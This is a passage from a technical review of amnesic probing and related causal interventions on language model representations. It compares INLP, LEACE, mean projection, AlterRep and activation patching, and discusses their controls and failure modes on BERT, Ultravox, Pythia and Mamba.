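Billa used LEACE to remove 159 dimensions of information about the spoken words from nine layers at once, so that the model couldn't recover it from layers in between. In sorting spoken news items into four topics, the model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 0.0%, while removing 159 random dimensions lowered it only to 78.9%. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 0.0%, while the random control lowered it only to 84.6%. Billa concludes that the model needs its internal text representations.

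The control shows that these directions matter, but a score of zero is suspiciously low. A model that had lost the transcript but could still answer would be right by chance about a quarter of the time with four topics and half the time with two options. Ultravox had apparently stopped giving valid answers. Billa applied the erasure both while the model processed the audio and while it generated its answer, so the erasure may have destroyed its ability to produce words, whether or not it relies on a transcript.

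Billa also removed pitch and loudness, which probes could read in every layer tested. Accuracy on recognising emotions fell only from 40.8% to 37.7%, and on detecting sarcasm from 57.2% to 53.2%. Billa concludes that Ultravox has this acoustic information but largely doesn't use it. But removing these two dimensions lowered accuracy on news topics by 12.9 points, three times as much as removing 159 random ones. Billa suspects that the synthetic voices in that task caused this drop. A control with two random dimensions would make both results easier to interpret.

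In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested a case where the right answer is known. Jiang fine-tuned two small pretrained models, the transformer Pythia-160M and the recurrent Mamba-130M, to read a string of zeros and ones and report at every position whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (its parity). A model that solves this task must use parity, since parity is the required output. Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 256 of the 768 directions in one layer.

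Jiang measured the drop as a share of the model's advantage over chance, so 1 means a fall to guessing. The drop was 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, while removing 256 random directions instead produced drops of only 0.024 and 0.013. The test's result was therefore correct, even though probes could still read parity to some extent in most runs. The drop varied widely across each model's four training runs.

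As a shortcut, many studies project out only the direction that a single probe found. This would have led to the wrong conclusion here, as it never lowered Pythia's accuracy by more than 3.6 points on average. The drop was small because the projection left parity in the vectors. In a smaller, four-layer Mamba model, a new probe trained after the projection scored 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before. Jiang therefore recommends retraining the probe on the altered vectors before interpreting any change in the model's output.

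A model's behavior can stay the same even after full linear removal. In one run of the four-layer Mamba, INLP at the last layer reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, near the chance level of 50%, but the model still solved the task. Because this was the last layer, the output presumably depended on parity in a nonlinear form that the probes had missed.

Jiang's second task, counting open brackets, had the same problem that Elazar and colleagues had with dependency labels. Removing 256 random directions eliminated 0.418 of Pythia's advantage over chance, which left much less room for a difference between this control and removing the probe's directions. For the four-layer models, Jiang therefore compared the two conditions after removing only 32 directions. Removing the probe's directions eliminated 0.83 of the transformer's advantage, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

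## How the test goes wrong, and what reduces the errors

Most wrong answers in amnesic probing come from the removal step. It can delete information unrelated to the property, remove a correlated feature instead of the property, or produce vectors unlike any the model normally computes.

### Removing too much

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the BERT experiments to see whether mean projection and LEACE do less unrelated damage than INLP. INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels, 765 for fine part of speech and 240 for coarse part of speech. The other two methods removed 41, 45 and 12. (The data for the remaining three properties were unavailable.) Before removal, BERT predicted 94.12% of the visible words correctly. Afterwards its accuracy was:

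| Property | INLP: removal / control | Mean projection: removal / control | LEACE: removal / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 / 4.67 | 79.49 / 93.98 | 86.82 / 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 / 4.86 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 70.96 / 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 / 90.21 | 86.87 / 94.05 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

(In percent. "Control" is the random-direction control.)

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for dependency labels and fine part of speech, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses either. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more harm for all three properties. The same was true with masked words. Removing dependency labels by mean projection lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 44.61%, while random removal left it at 56.70%. This is much better evidence that BERT uses dependency labels than the original experiments provided.

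INLP's two failures are partly an artefact of the control. Vectors of 768 numbers can't have 779 independent directions, so INLP's 779 directions must overlap. By one estimate, removing them left the test vectors with about 110 independent dimensions. But 779 random directions cover the whole space, so removing those must have set every vector to zero. BERT scored 4.67% with this control, the same as when every vector was set to zero in the original study. A fair control would have removed only as many dimensions as INLP did.

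INLP did a lot of unrelated damage. Restoring the true dependency labels brought accuracy back to only 87.06% after INLP, compared with 96.75% after mean projection.

The random-direction control is too lenient for mean projection because it matches the number of directions removed but not the variance they carry. On average, 41 random directions contain about 5% of a vector's squared length. Mean projection removes directions in which the class averages differ, and these contain more. After mean projection removed dependency labels, the average cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was 0.83, so the vectors had lost roughly 31% of their squared length (1 − 0.83²).

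The experiments happen to include a better comparison, the INLP control for coarse part of speech. It removed 240 random directions, which also gave a similarity of 0.83, and BERT's accuracy was 90.21%. Accuracy was lower, at 79.49%, after mean projection removed dependency labels, so the effect seems to be real. Both part-of-speech effects are also larger than the effect of this stricter control.

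Mean projection also shows more clearly which words are affected. It lowered accuracy by 68 points on determiners and 5 on nouns, whereas INLP lowered it by 79 and 16. Much of the drop INLP caused on nouns was therefore probably unrelated to part of speech, although the percentages suggest that only 34 determiners and 117 nouns were tested.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report only one run of each experiment, and INLP's results can vary between runs. Fine-grained part of speech passed the random-direction control in the original study but failed it in the rerun, where INLP removed 180 more directions than in the original. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection, which takes less computation, and adding LEACE if the controls indicate a problem.

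### Probes that read correlated features

Removing fewer directions doesn't help if the probe found the wrong ones. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on features correlated with the property even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose a person's vector has two numbers. The first is positive for doctors and negative for lawyers, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. A classifier predicts profession from the first number alone. The women have the vectors (0.6, 0.8), (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and the men have (−0.6, −0.8), (1, −3) and (−1, −3).

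A gender probe could classify every vector correctly using only the second number, but the nearest vectors, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), would be only 0.8 from the boundary. With the weights (0.6, 0.8), both are 1 away and all the others are farther. A support vector machine maximizes the distance to the nearest vectors, so it also gives weight to the first number, profession, because profession happens to match gender in those two vectors.

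Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) sends (1, 3) to (−0.8, 0.6) and (1, −3) to (2.08, −1.56). Both people are doctors, but the classifier now labels the woman a lawyer. The new first number is 0.64*x*₁ − 0.48*x*₂, so the decision depends on gender, which the classifier did not use before. Accuracy on the four easier cases drops from 100% to 50%.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training classifiers that could not have learned to use a property. One used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to decide whether a sentence contradicted another. Negation words such as "never" are a clue to contradiction, so the researchers trained this classifier only on examples without them. Two similar classifiers worked on tweets. One predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the other predicted whether its sentiment was positive. For these, the properties to remove were the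 tweet author's gender and race.

They then froze each model and ran INLP on data in which the property and the correct answer were correlated. They measured the correlation by κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree, so 0.5 means no correlation. The contradiction classifier fell to random guessing at every κ they tested above 0.5, and the two tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy, although INLP should have had no effect on any of them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that the classifiers used these properties.

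Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier more sensitive to the property being removed. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and INLP was used to remove sentence length. With κ = 0.8, accuracy began to fall after a few rounds. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

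Kumar and colleagues based this conclusion on the drop in accuracy alone, without the random-direction and gold-label controls. In the doctor-and-lawyer example, these controls would not have caught the error after one round. If the two numbers were part of a vector of 768, removing a random direction would hardly affect accuracy on profession. The gold-label control would also have been misleading. Gender and the remaining number together determine profession in this example, so restoring gender would return accuracy to 100%, as if the classifier had simply been missing gender.

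But INLP would run a second round, because a probe could still predict gender from what remained, and that round would reduce every vector to zero. Giving the model the true gender would then restore accuracy to only 67%, which would show that INLP had also removed something besides gender.

The gold-label control is least reliable when the property correlates strongly with the correct answer. If the two agree in 90% of examples, a retrained output layer can reach 90% accuracy from the restored label alone.

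Balancing the data so that the property no longer predicts the answer can reduce these errors. At κ = 0.5, INLP did not harm the contradiction classifier, but accuracy on the artificial task still eventually fell to chance. Mean projection can also help. In the example, it would leave all six decisions unchanged because it averages over all the vectors instead of relying on the hardest cases. But if women were more often doctors throughout the data, the first number would differ on average between women and men. Linear guarding requires equal averages, so any method that achieved it would also have to alter the information about profession.

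Kumar and colleagues also propose running a removal method on a classifier known not to use the property. If the method makes the classifier depend on the property, the method isn't safe to use. This check is sensible for small classifiers but hard to apply to word prediction in BERT, since nobody has a BERT known to ignore part of speech.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that such failures had appeared only in work on preventing models from relearning a property through further training. Amnesic probing instead uses a frozen model. This isn't a good answer to Kumar and colleagues, who kept both the encoder and the classifier frozen in their main experiments. They also tried retraining the classifier after each round, and accuracy dropped similarly. But Canby and colleagues are right that the critics had not tested methods that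 change a property's value instead of deleting it.

### Incomplete and unnatural removal

Canby and colleagues compared both kinds of method on subject-verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", BERT has to predict that the hidden verb is "locks" rather than "lock". An intervention should change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without affecting that of "keys".

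They evaluated the altered vectors with validation probes trained on separate data. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changes the target property. A removal is complete if the validation probe assigns singular and plural equal probability. If the probe still assigns singular a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.2. A method that sets the property to its opposite value is complete if the probe assigns that value a probability of 100%. Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes the probe's prediction about the other noun. Reliability combines completeness *C* and selectivity *S* as 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), which is low if either is low.

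| Method (final layer) | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removes) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (sets the opposite value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (sets the opposite value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

(Each method at its most reliable setting. RLACE is another linear removal method. FGSM moves the vector in a direction that changes the answer of a nonlinear probe.)

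AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. In the earlier three-number example, INLP split the vector (2, 1, 5) into 2*w*₁, 5*w*₂ and a remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 0), and kept only the remainder. If positive scores indicate a noun, AlterRep turns the vector into a non-noun by reversing the other two parts:

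(0.8, −0.6, 0) − 2*w*₁ − 5*w*₂ = (−0.4, −2.2, −5)

Every probe now classifies the vector as a non-noun. A multiplier, α, scales the reversed parts. This is a counterfactual intervention, which sets the property to another value, such as plural instead of singular.

The same classifiers may give such different results because, as Canby and colleagues point out, no English sentence has a noun without number. If AlterRep changes "boy" to plural, the new vector resembles the one for "boys", but no sentence corresponds to a vector with its number deleted. A similar problem can arise when researchers edit the text itself. According to *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a language model may infer a deleted detail, such as a person's race, from a correlated one, such as the name. If the edit states a different race instead, the model may use the stated race rather than infer one.

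This explanation is plausible, but the low scores for removal may partly come from the measurement. The validation probes were not trained on altered vectors, so their outputs for a deleted property may be arbitrary. About 70% of the subjects were singular, and the probes' training data was similarly unbalanced. A probe that found no information and always gave singular a 70% probability would yield a completeness of only 0.6. Training a new probe on the altered vectors would better test whether any information was left. Canby and colleagues argue that BERT's layers were never trained on such vectors either, which is a fair reason to care how a frozen probe responds. They did not test LEACE, so the ranking may not apply to the best linear removal method. Their experiments also covered only one task in one model.

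BERT chose the right verb form 98.62% of the time before AlterRep's intervention and almost never after it, at most values of α. This is stronger evidence that BERT uses what the probe found than a fall to chance would be. General damage to the vectors could reduce accuracy to chance, but it probably wouldn't make BERT choose the wrong form nearly every time.

Ravfogel and colleagues' relative-clause experiment shows how specific such predictions can be. In "the skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the relative clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT treated the hidden verb as inside the clause, it should make the verb agree with "officers" instead. Setting the vector to "inside" raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points. Setting it to "outside" lowered this probability by at most 2 points, but it had started at only 8%. In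 sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, it fell by up to 16 points.

Altering random directions did not produce this pattern. As expected, the intervention had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but in the 12-layer model only interventions in layers 5 to 8 had the predicted effect. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that the failures in other layers are weaker evidence because their probes were linear.

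The best method also depends on the layer. Canby and colleagues found that AlterRep was most reliable in layers 10 to 12, and gradient methods such as FGSM in layers 1 to 9. They suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in the earlier layers.

A probe's boundary may also differ from the one the model uses. For this reason, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) did not use a probe in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. Their method changes the vector directly so that "are" becomes more likely than "is". By Canby and colleagues' measure, it was more reliable than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. But it is less useful for testing whether a model uses grammatical number, because in the last layer it just adds the difference between the output weights for "are" and "is", which would favour "are" even if the model had no representation of number.

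### Copying a value from another sentence

Activation patching replaces part of a model's vector with the value it has in a real sentence. A researcher runs BERT on a sentence about "the boys" and records the part of the vector that lies along the probe's directions. The researcher then runs BERT on the same sentence with "the boy" and replaces the same part of its vector with the recorded one. If BERT now gives a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one, the copied part carried number information that BERT can use.

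As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, patching tests whether the copied information is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while amnesic probing tests what happens without it. Patching also doesn't require choosing a multiplier such as AlterRep's α, but the researcher must choose which layer, word and part of the vector to patch, and a poor choice can obscure the result.

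Copying part of a natural vector into another can still produce an unnatural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which all natural vectors lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. The paper also reports similar departures from the natural range in language models under three common kinds of intervention. Such departures are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they can activate parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary text.

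Suppose plural subjects have the vector (1, 0) and singular ones (−1, 0), but later layers use only the second coordinate. That coordinate is always 0, so the model doesn't use grammatical number here. Patching along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from a plural sentence into a singular one gives (0, 1). Because the second coordinate has changed, the output may change too, which would falsely suggest that the model uses grammatical number.

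Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through such a dormant pathway, but Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts the dispute. The risk is probably greater for methods that choose directions by their effect on the output. A linear probe that starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent would not find the diagonal, because the second number is 0 in all its training data.
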